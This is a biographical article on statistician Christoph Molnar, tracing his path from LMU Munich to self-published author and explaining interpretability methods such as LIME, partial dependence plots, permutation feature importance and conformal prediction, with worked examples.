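# Christoph Molnar: from statistics at LMU Munich to independent author

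## From statistics at LMU Munich to a book written in public (2010–2019)

Christoph Molnar is a German statistician and author who writes about machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Most readers know him through *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a book on how to find out what a trained prediction model does, which is free to read online. The notes to the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Interpretable Machine Learning* describe him as "one of the main people to know" in the field. By March 2025 the book's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub had 4,858 stars, the site's form of bookmark, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, its entry in the ecosyste.ms index of open-source projects. Molnar's newsletter *Mindful Modeler* had over 16,000 subscribers in May 2026. He received a doctorate from LMU Munich (Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität) in 2022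 and then lived off his self-published books until July 2026, when he announced that he was looking for a job in a team again.

### Features, black boxes and a rejected loan

In a January 2019 interview, Leanpub's *Christoph Molnar, Author of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar contrasted ordinary programming, in which a person writes explicit instructions (if this happens, do that), with machine learning, in which the computer extracts the knowledge from data. He gave the example of a bank that wants to predict whether people will pay back a loan. Such a bank can start from a table of past customers. Each row is a customer, and each column except the last is a feature, or input variable, such as salary or type of employment contract. The last column records whether the customer repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a function f that turns a customer's features x into a prediction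 f(x) close to the recorded outcome, and the bank then applies f to applicants whose outcome nobody knows yet. Learning from examples that include the right answer is called supervised learning.

A loan officer can read off what salary contributes if f is a short formula, but not if f consists of a thousand decision trees. A model is called a black box when its inner workings are too complex for a person to follow or its owner hides them. Interpretable machine learning is the set of methods for understanding what a trained model does, and Molnar treats "explainable AI" as nearly the same thing.

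You can learn a lot about a black-box model without looking inside it. When a model rejects a loan applicant, the bank can change just one entry in the application, say from a temporary contract to a permanent one, and run the model again. If the model then approves the loan, the contract mattered for this applicant. A computer can search through many such changes for one that would get the loan approved, and the bank can tell the applicant to earn more, for example, or give up five credit cards. Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation. It describes only the model, and probing the model can't show whether a person with five fewer credit cards is really more likely to repay.

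The search needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, which makes it model-agnostic. According to *DataHack Radio #20*, Dar's (2019) account of another podcast with Molnar, the advantage of such methods is that they carry over to kinds of model not yet in common use. Molnar also conceded in that podcast that people mean different things by interpretability. A manager may want a rough overview of the model, while someone else wants to follow every step to the result.

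### A statistician on Kaggle

Molnar grew up in Munich and studied electrical engineering for half a year before giving it up. He told Leanpub that statistics attracted him because he could use it in medicine, insurance or any other field, and did not have to choose among them yet. In his CV, he lists a bachelor's degree from LMU in September 2012, with a thesis on automatically generating interactive maps in SVG, a graphics format for web pages. He lists a master's degree in October 2014, with a thesis that modelled how a tourism company's customers make bookings.

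As a student he also worked at a start-up that built software to sort documents, for example by recognising whether a PDF was a bill or a reminder. People labelled the training documents by hand, starting with the company's own. Molnar saw two possible sources of error. If someone always mislabelled a certain kind of bill, the model would learn the same mistake, and the start-up's own documents might look different from its customers'.

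During the master's he entered his first contest on Kaggle, a website where participants compete to make the most accurate predictions on a given set of data. He brought two models. One was a linear regression, which predicts

β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

so that each coefficient β gives the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit. The other was a generalized additive model, which puts a smooth curve f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂) and so on in place of each straight-line term. An analyst can read both feature by feature. In a later podcast, DataTalks.Club's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar remembered having been "really, really bad at the competition".

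He attributed this to approaching the task only as a statistician. A statistician thinks about the process that generated the data and picks a model to match it. Molnar had looked at the features and decided that the task called for a generalized additive model. A machine learning practitioner sets part of the data aside, fits many models to the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the part set aside. Molnar had no such validation set, so he had little way of finding out that his reasoning had led him to a model that predicted poorly.

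He then learned decision trees, random forests (which combine the predictions of many trees) and other ensembles. They predicted better, but he lost his habit from statistics of understanding the data through a model he could read. Random forests came with a ranking of the most important features, but he felt that parts were missing. When he asked other people why they did not use machine learning for a problem, the answer, as Dar quotes it, was always that they could not explain how it worked and that "management will not accept a black box model".

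### The free day

After his master's, Molnar left the university for Switzerland. He was a data scientist at Centralway AG, a financial technology start-up, from November 2014 to November 2015, and then a statistician at the SCQM Foundation, which does research on rheumatic diseases, from January 2016 to August 2017. Many people had advised him to do a doctorate, but he refused because of his master's thesis. Although the thesis had gone well, he had put himself under so much pressure to get everything right that he promised himself never to do that kind of writing again.

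Working made him less of a perfectionist. He told Leanpub that he saw how imperfect most professional work is, and that deadlines made him finish things that could not be perfect. His second job took only four days a week, and he had resolved not to be lazy on the fifth. On one of these free days he read *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any model. LIME was attractive to a statistician who had moved to models he could no longer interpret, because it offered a chance of understanding a complex model without replacing it.

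He looked for more, expecting plenty of books and tutorials. According to his *Preface by the Author*, he found only research papers and a few scattered blog posts, with no overview. So he began to write one, partly to learn the subject himself. The book's repository dates from 22 March 2017, while he was still at SCQM. That October he began the doctorate he had ruled out, and in *Books* he says it grew out of the side project.

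### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A black-box model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole, but a simple model can often approximate its behaviour near a single case. LIME builds that simple model.

1. Describe the case in parts that a person understands, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. Each part has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing.
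2. Create many variations of the case by removing parts at random.
3. Run the black box on every variation and record its predictions.
4. Give each variation a weight, higher the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with only a few features, to the recorded predictions, so that heavily weighted variations count for more. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

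L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the black box and πₓ(z) is the weight of a variation z of the case x. The loss L is the weighted sum of squared differences between the two models' predictions, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. They implemented the penalty by allowing at most K features, which they selected with the lasso, a procedure that forces most coefficients to zero.

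In the *LIME* chapter of the book's 2025 edition, Molnar works through an example using the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", posted under a YouTube music video. The black box is a very deep decision tree that estimates the probability that a comment is spam. Each variation of the comment is weighted by the share of the original seven words it keeps, with the smiley counted as a word.

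| Variation | Predicted probability of spam | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The probability is 0.99 when "channel!" remains in the comment and 0.17 when it is removed, so the linear model gives that word a large coefficient, about 6.2, and the other listed words zero. For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", all the coefficients are zero because removing words does not change the prediction.

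Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people catch a bad model by building one on purpose. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies with 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 suggested it might be using snow; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect is large, but the same students answered both times, and some might have thought of snow on a second look without the explanations.

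The fault in the paper's other example was not planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism got 94% of held-out posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages the researchers collected about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above guessing.

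Molnar recommends the method that drew him in "only with great care" for tables of data, mainly because nobody has a good way to choose the width of the neighbourhood. The standard Python software uses 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and he wonders where the 0.75 comes from. In an example with a single feature, he shows that a different width can turn a positive effect into a negative one. For tables, the software also draws each feature separately and ignores correlations, so it may learn from cases that would hardly ever occur. Repeating the random sampling can also produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

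### A book in instalments

Molnar wrote the book in R, a programming language for statistics, using bookdown, an add-on that turns text and code into a website with figures computed from the data. When he had a few chapters, he announced the site on Twitter and was surprised by how many people read it. Machine Learning Street Talk dates the first version to 2018. He added chapters one at a time, which felt to him more like blogging than climbing a mountain. He told DataTalks.Club that without the early response he might have stopped at half a book. Neither a degree nor a journal's acceptance depended on the book, so he could use analogies and jokes, and he lost his fear of writing.

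Most chapters follow the same order: a summary of one method, an explanation without formulas, the mathematical theory, an application to real data, strengths and weaknesses, and the available software. The early version also had short stories near the front. In one, a medical pump kills a patient by giving them too much morphine. In another, a woman cannot enter the subway because her "civic trust score" has dropped for reasons she doesn't know.

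He put the source on GitHub as well. The licence terms in a copy on uithub, which has a 2019 copyright notice, let anyone share and adapt the book non-commercially if they credit him and keep the same licence. The code is free for almost any use. Readers could propose corrections or whole chapters, and Verena Haunschmid wrote the section on LIME for images. The tools were still new when Molnar wrote the code. Above the functions for the text example, he noted that LIME could not yet handle text and added, "Doing it myself now". His version makes 500 variations of a comment by default and fits a weighted logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

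English is not his first language, and he used DeepL, a neural machine translation service, to revise his writing. He had it translate a passage from English into German and back, then compared the result with his own text line by line and kept whichever wording he preferred. He seldom looked at the German. The process removed typos and put commas in the right places. Later he added a paid edition through Leanpub, a platform for self-published books, to make the project look "a bit more official". Converting the files took longer than he expected because some formulas broke the conversion and the error messages did not help him find which ones. The Leanpub sales page links to the free version.

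### What he expected in January 2019

At the time of the Leanpub interview, Molnar was in the second year of his doctorate. He thought explanations matter for larger decisions, for decisions that someone believes are wrong, and for experts such as doctors who have to work with a system. He did not think every prediction needs one, since people trust a navigation app because it has worked before.

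He was sceptical of much that companies sold as AI. On Twitter he had mocked Faception, which offered to infer from photographs of faces whether someone was a terrorist or a bingo player. He suggested a test that requires no technical training, which is to ask what the company wants to predict, what it uses as input, and whether the input can contain the answer. A model that seems to recognise a character trait may have relied on the setting of the photograph, much as the wolf classifier had relied on snow.

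He expected regulation to differ by sector. Makers of medical products must already prove that their products are safe and work as intended, and he thought interpretability would become a requirement once those products contained machine learning. He was not sure how else a manufacturer could prove safety and reliability. The newsgroup classifier partly supports his view, since its good score on held-out data had hidden a serious fault. But testing it on web pages exposed the same fault without any explanation of the model, so a regulator could also require tests on data from other sources.

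In 2019 Molnar would not say whether self-driving cars would arrive in 10 years or in 200, and he saw no sign that chatbots were working. He had heard of start-ups where people secretly typed the answers, in the hope that a machine would learn to take over. He put his hopes in smaller jobs, such as sorting a large company's documents or labelling its images. Chatbots have since become everyday tools, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, has reached hundreds of millions of users.

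## Doctoral research on model-agnostic interpretation (2017–2022)

### A thesis made of ten papers

Molnar wrote his doctorate at LMU under Bernd Bischl, in Bischl's computational statistics group. Giuseppe Casalicchio has led the group's interpretability research since it began in 2017, according to the LMU web page *Interpretable Machine Learning (IML) / Explainable AI (XAI)*, which lists Molnar as a member until 2021. The Centre Digitisation.Bavaria (ZD.B) and the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) funded the work.

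He submitted his thesis, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, on 15 February 2022 and defended it on 6 July. The referees were Bischl, Fabian Scheipl and Giles Hooker. Hooker was an apt choice because he and Lucas Mentch had published the paper *Please Stop Permuting Features* in 2019, and one of the thesis's two main methods works by permuting (shuffling) features.

The thesis collects ten papers, and Molnar is first author on six. He wrote all of a short history of the field and most of a paper on correlated features, for which Gunnar König supplied the proofs. He started and coordinated a nine-author paper on common mistakes and wrote three of its chapters. He had the initial idea for a general framework, which Christian Scholbeck developed and wrote up. König, Casalicchio and Susanne Dandl are first authors on the other three papers. Molnar deliberately focused on understanding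 established methods rather than inventing new ones.

### Two methods and the four steps they share

A partial dependence plot (PDP) is a curve of the model's average prediction as one feature is set to different values. Suppose a bank wants the curve for salary. It sets every customer's salary to 2,000 euros, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. Then it does the same for 3,000 euros, and so on. In symbols, the height of the curve at the value v is

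PDPⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where j is the feature, n is the number of customers and x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for everything in customer i's row except feature j.

Permutation feature importance (PFI) is the rise in a model's error when someone shuffles the values of one feature, so that each customer gets another customer's salary. If x̃ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the shuffled value and L measures the error of a prediction, then

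PFIⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(x̃ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)) − L(yᵢ, f(x⁽ⁱ⁾))].

If shuffling raises the average error from 4 to 9, the PFI is 5. The calculation requires data not used in training, because errors on the training data are usually too small.

In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (2019), Scholbeck, Molnar, Heumann and colleagues showed that these and many other methods follow the same four steps, which they abbreviated to SIPA. The steps for the PDP of salary are as follows.

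1. Sampling: choose the customers to use.
2. Intervention: make a copy of their data for each salary on a grid and overwrite the salary column.
3. Prediction: run the model on every copy.
4. Aggregation: average the predictions for each salary.

In PFI, shuffling is the intervention and comparing the errors is the aggregation. LIME fits less neatly because its last step trains a simple model. Scholbeck and colleagues had to count training as a kind of aggregation, and under a definition that wide, almost any method of probing a black box would qualify.

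The scheme was more useful for writing software. Molnar published the R package iml in June 2018, before the SIPA paper appeared. The user supplies the data and a model, which iml wraps in a standard object so that the rest of the code can treat a random forest and a neural network alike. Each interpretation method then only has to define its own intervention and aggregation. The first published version covered seven methods, including PDPs, PFI, LIME and Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features.

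### A flat curve for a feature that matters

A PDP is an average, and averages can cancel out. Take the model f = x₁·x₂ and three cases in which x₂ is −1, 0 and 1. If we set x₁ to some value v, the three predictions are −v, 0 and v. Their average is

(−v + 0 + v)/3 = 0

whatever v is, so the PDP of x₁ is a flat line. But x₁ changes the prediction in two of the three cases, downwards in one and upwards in the other. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

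Drawing the three lines separately before averaging them solves this problem. These lines are individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, and here one falls, one stays flat and one rises. PFI would also show that x₁ matters. If the model predicts perfectly, shuffling x₁ creates an error whenever x₂ is not zero and x₁ gets a new value. But PFI would not show the direction of the effect or that x₂ is involved.

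### Twenty-year-olds with thirty years of experience

PDPs and PFI both change one feature and leave the others as they are. This causes trouble when features depend on each other, as age and work experience do. Shuffling the experience column in a table of employees may give a 20-year-old 30 years of experience. The training data included no one like that, so nothing kept the model's prediction sensible, and no such person exists for the prediction to be right about. Using a model on combinations of feature values unlike those in its training data is called extrapolation. LIME's software has the same problem with tabular data.

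*Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features* (Molnar, König, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2020) gives an example with the model f = exp(x₁ + x₂). In the example's data, x₁ and x₂ are never negative and never add up to more than 1, so no real case gets a prediction above e, about 2.72. The partial dependence plot (PDP) reaches about 3.6 at x₁ = 1 because it combines this value with every x₂ in the data, including large ones that occur only when x₁ is small. The curve describes the formula correctly, but someone who reads it as the average prediction for real cases with a high x₁ will be misled. Extrapolation would not distort the shape of the curve if the model added up a separate effect for each feature.

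One solution is conditional PFI, which draws replacement values that are plausible given the other features. Unlike ordinary PFI, it measures how much worse the model gets if it loses one feature but keeps all the others. In the model f = x₁ − 0.1x₂ + x₃, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.978, x₁ and x₃ have the same coefficient and the same ordinary PFI. But the conditional PFI of x₁ is much lower, because x₂ already accounts for about 96% of the variation in x₁. If two features are copies of each other, both can score close to zero even though the model relies on them, and an analyst might wrongly remove both.

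Conditional PDPs have the opposite fault. In the same example, the conditional curve for x₂ rises although its coefficient is negative, because cases with a high x₂ also tend to have a high x₁. Molnar describes this as a tension between being true to the model and being true to the data.

*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar, Bischl and colleagues, 2020) lets the analyst choose which features to condition on, including ones that the model does not use. For example, a bank that leaves gender out of its model could check how much of occupation's importance remains once gender is known. If most of it disappears, the model may be picking up gender through occupation.

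### Shuffling within subgroups

Molnar, König and colleagues also proposed splitting the data into subgroups in which the feature depends less on the others. To study temperature, for example, they train a decision tree to predict it from the remaining features. The tree might first separate winter from the other seasons and then humid days from dry ones. They then shuffle temperature only within each final group, so that a January day no longer gets a July temperature, or they draw one PDP per group. The average of the groups' importances, weighted by group size, estimates the conditional PFI. Unlike with most alternatives, a person can see from the tree which features the method conditioned on.

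They tested the method on simulated data, where they could calculate the correct conditional PFI. The outcome was the sum of ten features, plus the product of two of them, plus noise, and they varied how the first feature depended on the others. They compared the subgroups with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations, and with imputation, which predicts the feature from the others and adds a random error. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimate (lower is better) over 1,000 repetitions, with 3,000 cases and ten features.

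| How the first feature depends on the others | Subgroups | Imputation | Knockoffs | Ordinary PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Linearly on one feature | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 37.40 |
| Linearly on nine features | 900.68 | 140.98 | 810.78 | 1,548.37 |
| Non-linearly on two features | 1.00 | 144.77 | 626.80 | 1,156.32 |

The subgroups did very well in the last row, but that test suited them because the first feature depended on whether two others were above or below zero, the kind of rule a decision tree learns. When the feature depended linearly on nine others, a tree needed far too many splits, and imputation did much better. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend imputation when a feature depends on many others.

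A second experiment used 42 real data sets to measure how closely the altered data resembled the originals. Across up to ten features per data set and 30 repetitions, the subgroups from the better type of tree had an average rank of 3.51 (lower is better), only slightly ahead of knockoffs at 3.70. Imputation averaged 4.25 and ordinary shuffling 6.82. Trees only two levels deep, with at most four groups, performed about as well as knockoffs, so the groups can be kept few enough to interpret.

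The third experiment measured how closely the curves matched the predictions of a random forest on six data sets. On wind data, the squared error fell from 44.84 for ordinary PDPs to 26.56 for subgroup PDPs, but on earthquake data it did not change. Some improvement is unsurprising, since up to four curves can follow a model more closely than one.

In an application to 731 days of bicycle rentals, the ordinary PDP suggested that the model predicted about the same number of rentals in spring, summer and autumn, and about 1,000 fewer in winter. The extra curves showed that among days with similar temperatures, predictions differed much more between seasons, especially when it was cold. Temperature was one of the two most important features overall but had no importance on humid summer days.

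### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to know how the world works, but a PDP describes only a model. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (2021), Molnar, König, Freiesleben and colleagues examined when these methods can also describe the world. They defined the correct curve and the correct importance as what the same formulas would give if applied to the true relationship between features and outcome. An estimate can differ from these because the model is systematically wrong, because the model varies with the training sample, or because the average uses a limited number of cases.

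They proved that if a learning method is right on average, its PDPs are right on average too. With squared errors, the same holds for conditional PFI, and for ordinary PFI if the feature is independent of the others. Being right on average is a demanding condition, because many methods allow some systematic error to make predictions more stable, and it is hard to check without knowing the truth.

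They retrained the model 15 times on resampled data to measure the second source of error, and calculated 95% confidence intervals. Because the samples overlap, the 15 models are too similar and the intervals are too narrow. In simulations with one common form of resampling, the intervals for PDPs contained the target only 38% to 59% of the time. A known correction raised this to between 86% and 98%. Even the corrected intervals can't reveal a systematic error, because their target was the average result of the learning method rather than the truth.

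Retraining can still change a conclusion about feature importance. In one random forest that predicted the quality of 1,599 wines, alcohol and sulphates looked almost equally important, but over the 15 retrained forests, alcohol was clearly more important.

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl proposed measuring the complexity of any model by the number of features it uses, the strength of its interactions and how complicated the curves showing each feature's individual effect are. Developers can use these measures to search for models that are both accurate and simple, and to compare a decision tree with a neural network on the same scale.

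Dandl, Molnar and colleagues worked on counterfactual explanations, which describe small changes to a case that would alter its prediction. A good counterfactual should reach the desired prediction, change few features, change them only slightly and describe a realistic case. Earlier methods mostly combined such goals in a single score, so someone had to weight them in advance. Dandl and colleagues instead searched for a set of counterfactuals that represent different trade-offs. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would approve either a smaller, shorter loan or the original loan with a higher income and a more stable job. The applicant can choose the more practical option, although a long list could be overwhelming.

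### How interpretations go wrong

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), a paper with nine authors, warns users about extrapolation, hidden interactions, and several mistakes that have little to do with the methods' formulas. Molnar and his co-authors illustrate most of these pitfalls with small simulations.

"General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models" warns against assuming that a single method suits every question. Molnar and his co-authors trained a model on 20 features unrelated to the outcome, and it picked up chance patterns in the small training set. A measure based on Shapley values correctly showed that the model's predictions depended on several of the features, while permutation feature importance (PFI) on new data correctly showed that none of them improved those predictions. The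 right measure therefore depends on whether an analyst wants to know which features the model relies on or which ones improve its predictions.

Another mistake is to interpret only one model when others predict equally well. The paper cites work by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin on COMPAS, a data set used to study predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. Among equally accurate models, those that relied less on criminal history relied more on race. A low importance for race in one model therefore does not show that race is unimportant in the data.

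Testing many features makes false discoveries more likely. With 50 irrelevant features and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks important is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A feature can also be important to a model without causing the outcome. In one simulation, a linear model explained 94% of the variation in the outcome and gave five features coefficients of nearly equal size, but three of the five did not cause the outcome.

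### Rudin's objection and the reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes when the stakes are high, as in bail decisions or medicine. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the person relying on it may not know which. She also denies that interpretable models generally predict worse, especially on tables with meaningful features. A judge who knows something that is not in the data, such as how serious the current charge is, can't weigh it properly without knowing what the model has already taken into account.

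In the thesis, Molnar replies that developers should include interpretable models in every comparison and choose a black box only if it brings a relevant gain in performance. He adds that Rudin's argument is about which model to choose, so it does not count against model-agnostic methods as such, which are useful for simple models too. For example, a PDP shows the average effect of a feature, which even a readable list of decision rules does not show.

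The first two parts are substantial concessions to Rudin. The pitfalls paper advises starting with simple models and cites several studies in which they did as well as complex ones. But neither part defines a relevant gain. In the wine example, the random forest's squared error was about a fifth lower than linear regression's. That may justify using the random forest to grade wine, but it is much less clear that a similar gain would justify using a black box in a bail hearing.

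The third part is correct but does not settle the hard case, in which a black box predicts much better and a court or hospital wants to use it. Rudin worries that its explanations will mislead people, and the thesis contains plenty of examples of how that can happen. Molnar could answer that PDPs and PFI average what the model actually does, whereas LIME imitates it with simple models, so the complaint about imperfect copies does not apply to them directly. However, an average can't explain why the model gave a particular defendant a high score. The reply works well for research and for finding faults in a model, but not for the high-stakes decisions about individuals that Rudin was writing about.

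### Doubts in the closing chapter

Molnar thought the field had reached a "first plateau" of maturity, with established methods, software and even start-ups. He was less sure about its foundations. Dependent features had caused problems throughout the ten papers, and he doubted that another variant of PFI would solve them. Perhaps researchers should ask why two features are related, and whether separating their effects corresponds to anything real. Researchers cannot answer these questions from the data alone, so he suggested turning to causal inference, which requires them to state their assumptions about what causes what.

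He also doubted that interpretability would ever have a single definition. He argued that nobody demands proof that the mean is the correct summary of incomes. Statisticians know that a few very high incomes distort it and often use the median instead. He wanted the same kind of practical knowledge about interpretation methods, gained from simulations and case studies, alongside methods derived from explicit mathematical requirements.

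Molnar's last doubts were about using interpretation methods in science. Most of the methods treat a trained model as fixed and ignore how different it might have been if trained on other data. Researchers were already reading the results as facts about the world, but Molnar wrote that the models and methods were "not ready for this use case".

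## Leaving employment to write and publish books (2021–2023)

### Two short jobs

Molnar's position as a doctoral candidate ended in May 2021, about nine months before he submitted his thesis. In his CV, he lists two short jobs from those months. From June to September 2021 he was a researcher at BIPS, an epidemiology institute in Bremen, and from October to December he was an AI consultant at the Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices. He became a self-employed author in March 2022.

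He told DataTalks.Club a slightly different story, in which he finished the doctorate first and then tried a postdoc and a job in industry for a few months each. But both jobs ended before he submitted the thesis in February 2022, and he had been self-employed for four months when he defended it in July. He may have been counting from the end of his paid position at LMU. He says that neither job felt right and that he quit both.

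When Molnar asked himself what was left, the only constant was writing books; he had hated writing papers. Looking back in *Time for a change* (2026), he called leaving employment to write them a "scary decision", because most authors can't live off their books. But he had savings, a support network and some income from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and he did not want to regret never having tried.

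### Publishing without a publisher

Technical publishers had approached him about *Interpretable Machine Learning* and about new books. After looking into how they work, he turned them down because he did not want their strict schedules, had heard that some of their editors were not very good, and would have received a much smaller share of the royalties. Leanpub pays authors 80% on purchases of $7.99 or more, according to its page for the bundle *Interpretable Machine Learning + Modeling Mindsets*. For paperbacks he uses Amazon's self-publishing service, which prints a copy when someone orders it, so he doesn't have to store books.

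Molnar conceded that a publisher's name can help, because it shows buyers that somebody else has approved the book. He had made up for not having a publisher for his first book by putting it online, where people could read it before deciding whether to pay.

Molnar told the DataTalks.Club podcast that he earned less as an author than during his doctorate, and that every step of his career had paid a little less than the one before. A book took him roughly half a year, and the money from a sale arrived about two months later, so someone who quit a job to write a first book would wait about eight months for any income. He advised people without experience or savings not to try it. He could have earned more as a data scientist but valued his freedom. When ChatGPT came out, he wondered whether becoming an author had been a smart choice. By the time of the podcast he was more relaxed, although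 language models were already producing plenty of books.

### What readers wanted

Molnar found that he could not write a book for eight hours a day. He spent part of the remaining time on social media and his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*, because a self-published author has to find his own readers. He also used the newsletter to try out material, including a five-week email course on conformal prediction, a method for measuring how uncertain predictions are. When the course proved popular, he turned it into a book. *Introduction To Conformal Prediction With Python* came out on 27 February 2023, eleven weeks after a reader tweeted that he was looking forward to the course.

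He chose that subject because he wanted to learn it, but he chose the next one partly based on website traffic. Google Analytics showed that the chapters on Shapley values and SHAP, which divide a prediction among the features, were by far the most visited in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. He had once underestimated the interest in these methods. In the preface to *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, Molnar (2023) recalls a Twitter survey asking people which interpretation method they used most. He offered LIME, permutation feature importance, partial dependence plots and "Other". Most people picked "Other", and many commented that SHAP was missing.

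Friends and colleagues read chapters of *Modeling Mindsets*, Molnar's second book, and he invited visitors to the draft's website to comment in Google Docs. For the next two books he recruited test readers through the newsletter. With the SHAP book he invited too many at once, and they all commented on the same weak passages. He concluded that it is better to ask a few people, revise, and show the new version to others. Test readers sometimes gave conflicting advice. One wanted a simple example at the start of a chapter, while another asked why an example came before the explanation.

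### One formula, several ways to use it

*Modeling Mindsets*, published in 2022, has fewer than 100 pages and almost no mathematics. Sebastian Raschka, another machine learning author, had a copy by 27 November, according to his post on Molnar's page for the book. In the preface, Molnar (2022) writes that his degree had given him an "almost pure frequentist mindset". Frequentists understand probability as how often something would happen over endless repetitions, and they rely on hypothesis tests and confidence intervals. This training had not helped him when his models predicted badly, as in his first Kaggle contest, or when a project called for reasoning about causes. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, an article by the statistician Leo Breiman, inspired the book and first showed him that modelling depends on how you see the world as well as on mathematics.

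People had asked Molnar whether linear regression is statistics or machine learning. He thinks the question is mistaken because the answer depends on how the modeller uses the regression. For example, a regression might predict a region's rice yield from rainfall, temperature and fertiliser use. A frequentist tests whether the coefficient for fertiliser could be due to chance. Someone trained in supervised learning checks how well the model predicts yields that were not used to fit it, and replaces it if a random forest does better. A third modeller wants to know whether more fertiliser would raise the yield. That requires assumptions about causes, since regions that use a lot of fertiliser may also have better irrigation. These assumptions may be false, and the regression formula cannot show whether they hold.

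In the draft chapter *Machine Learning*, Molnar compares machine learning and statistics to two ways of judging food. The machine learning practitioner goes by the taste, while the statistician also asks whether the cook used the right ingredients and cooking time. A model can satisfy the statistician and still predict badly, and a model that predicts well may explain little about the process behind the data.

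The book describes ten such mindsets, including Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs as data come in, and reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and learns from rewards. Molnar presents them as pure types that people mix in practice. In *The T-Shaped Modeler*, the draft of the closing chapter, he advises modelers to know a few in depth and have a working knowledge of the rest, so that they notice when their usual approach is the problem. His own specialities are frequentist statistics and supervised learning, but he says causal inference helped him and a colleague improve a statistical model and learn more about the treatment of axial spondyloarthritis, a rheumatic disease of the spine.

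That is one person's experience, but the advice is sensible, though hard to follow from this book alone. A reader's review, *Modelling Mindsets*, praises the book for helping people reason about which approach to use, but notes that it does not teach them to apply any.

### A set of answers instead of one

Molnar had first come across conformal prediction in a paper on feature importance, failed to understand it and moved on. About four years later it kept appearing on his Twitter feed, and he tried again. The method turns a model's output into a set or interval that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate.

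His book shows why this is useful with a fictional company that sorts dry beans into seven varieties. The data are real measurements of 13,611 beans. The company's model gives each variety a probability and classifies 75.8% of the test beans correctly. The company wants bags that are at least 95% pure, so its data scientist first selects the beans whose predicted variety has a probability of at least 95%. Only 89.6% of them are the predicted variety, so these probabilities are too high.

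Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, corrects for this with calibration cases held out of training. Suppose there are 99 of them and the target is 90%.

1. Run the trained model on the 99 cases, whose true classes are known.
2. Give each case the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. A bean that really is a Seker and got a probability of 0.9 for Seker scores 0.1. High scores mean that the model did badly.
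3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q. The rank comes from (n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the accepted error rate.
4. For a new case, put every class with 1 − p ≤ q into the prediction set.

If q is 0.8, for example, the set includes every variety with a probability of at least 0.2. A bean with 0.60 for Dermason, 0.35 for Seker and 0.05 for Sira gets the set {Dermason, Seker}.

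This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 (slightly more if there are ties), in which case the set contains the true class. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are wrong. Like the model-agnostic methods of Molnar's thesis, the method uses only the model's outputs.

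A bad model needs large sets to meet the guarantee. With 1,000 calibration beans and a target of 95%, the threshold was 0.99906, so a variety needed a probability of only about 0.001 to be included in the set. Of 1,611 new beans, 506 had one variety in their set, 871 had two, 233 had three and one had four. When Molnar raised the target to 99%, only 222 beans had a single variety in their set. A target of 100% would be useless, because every set would have to include all seven varieties.

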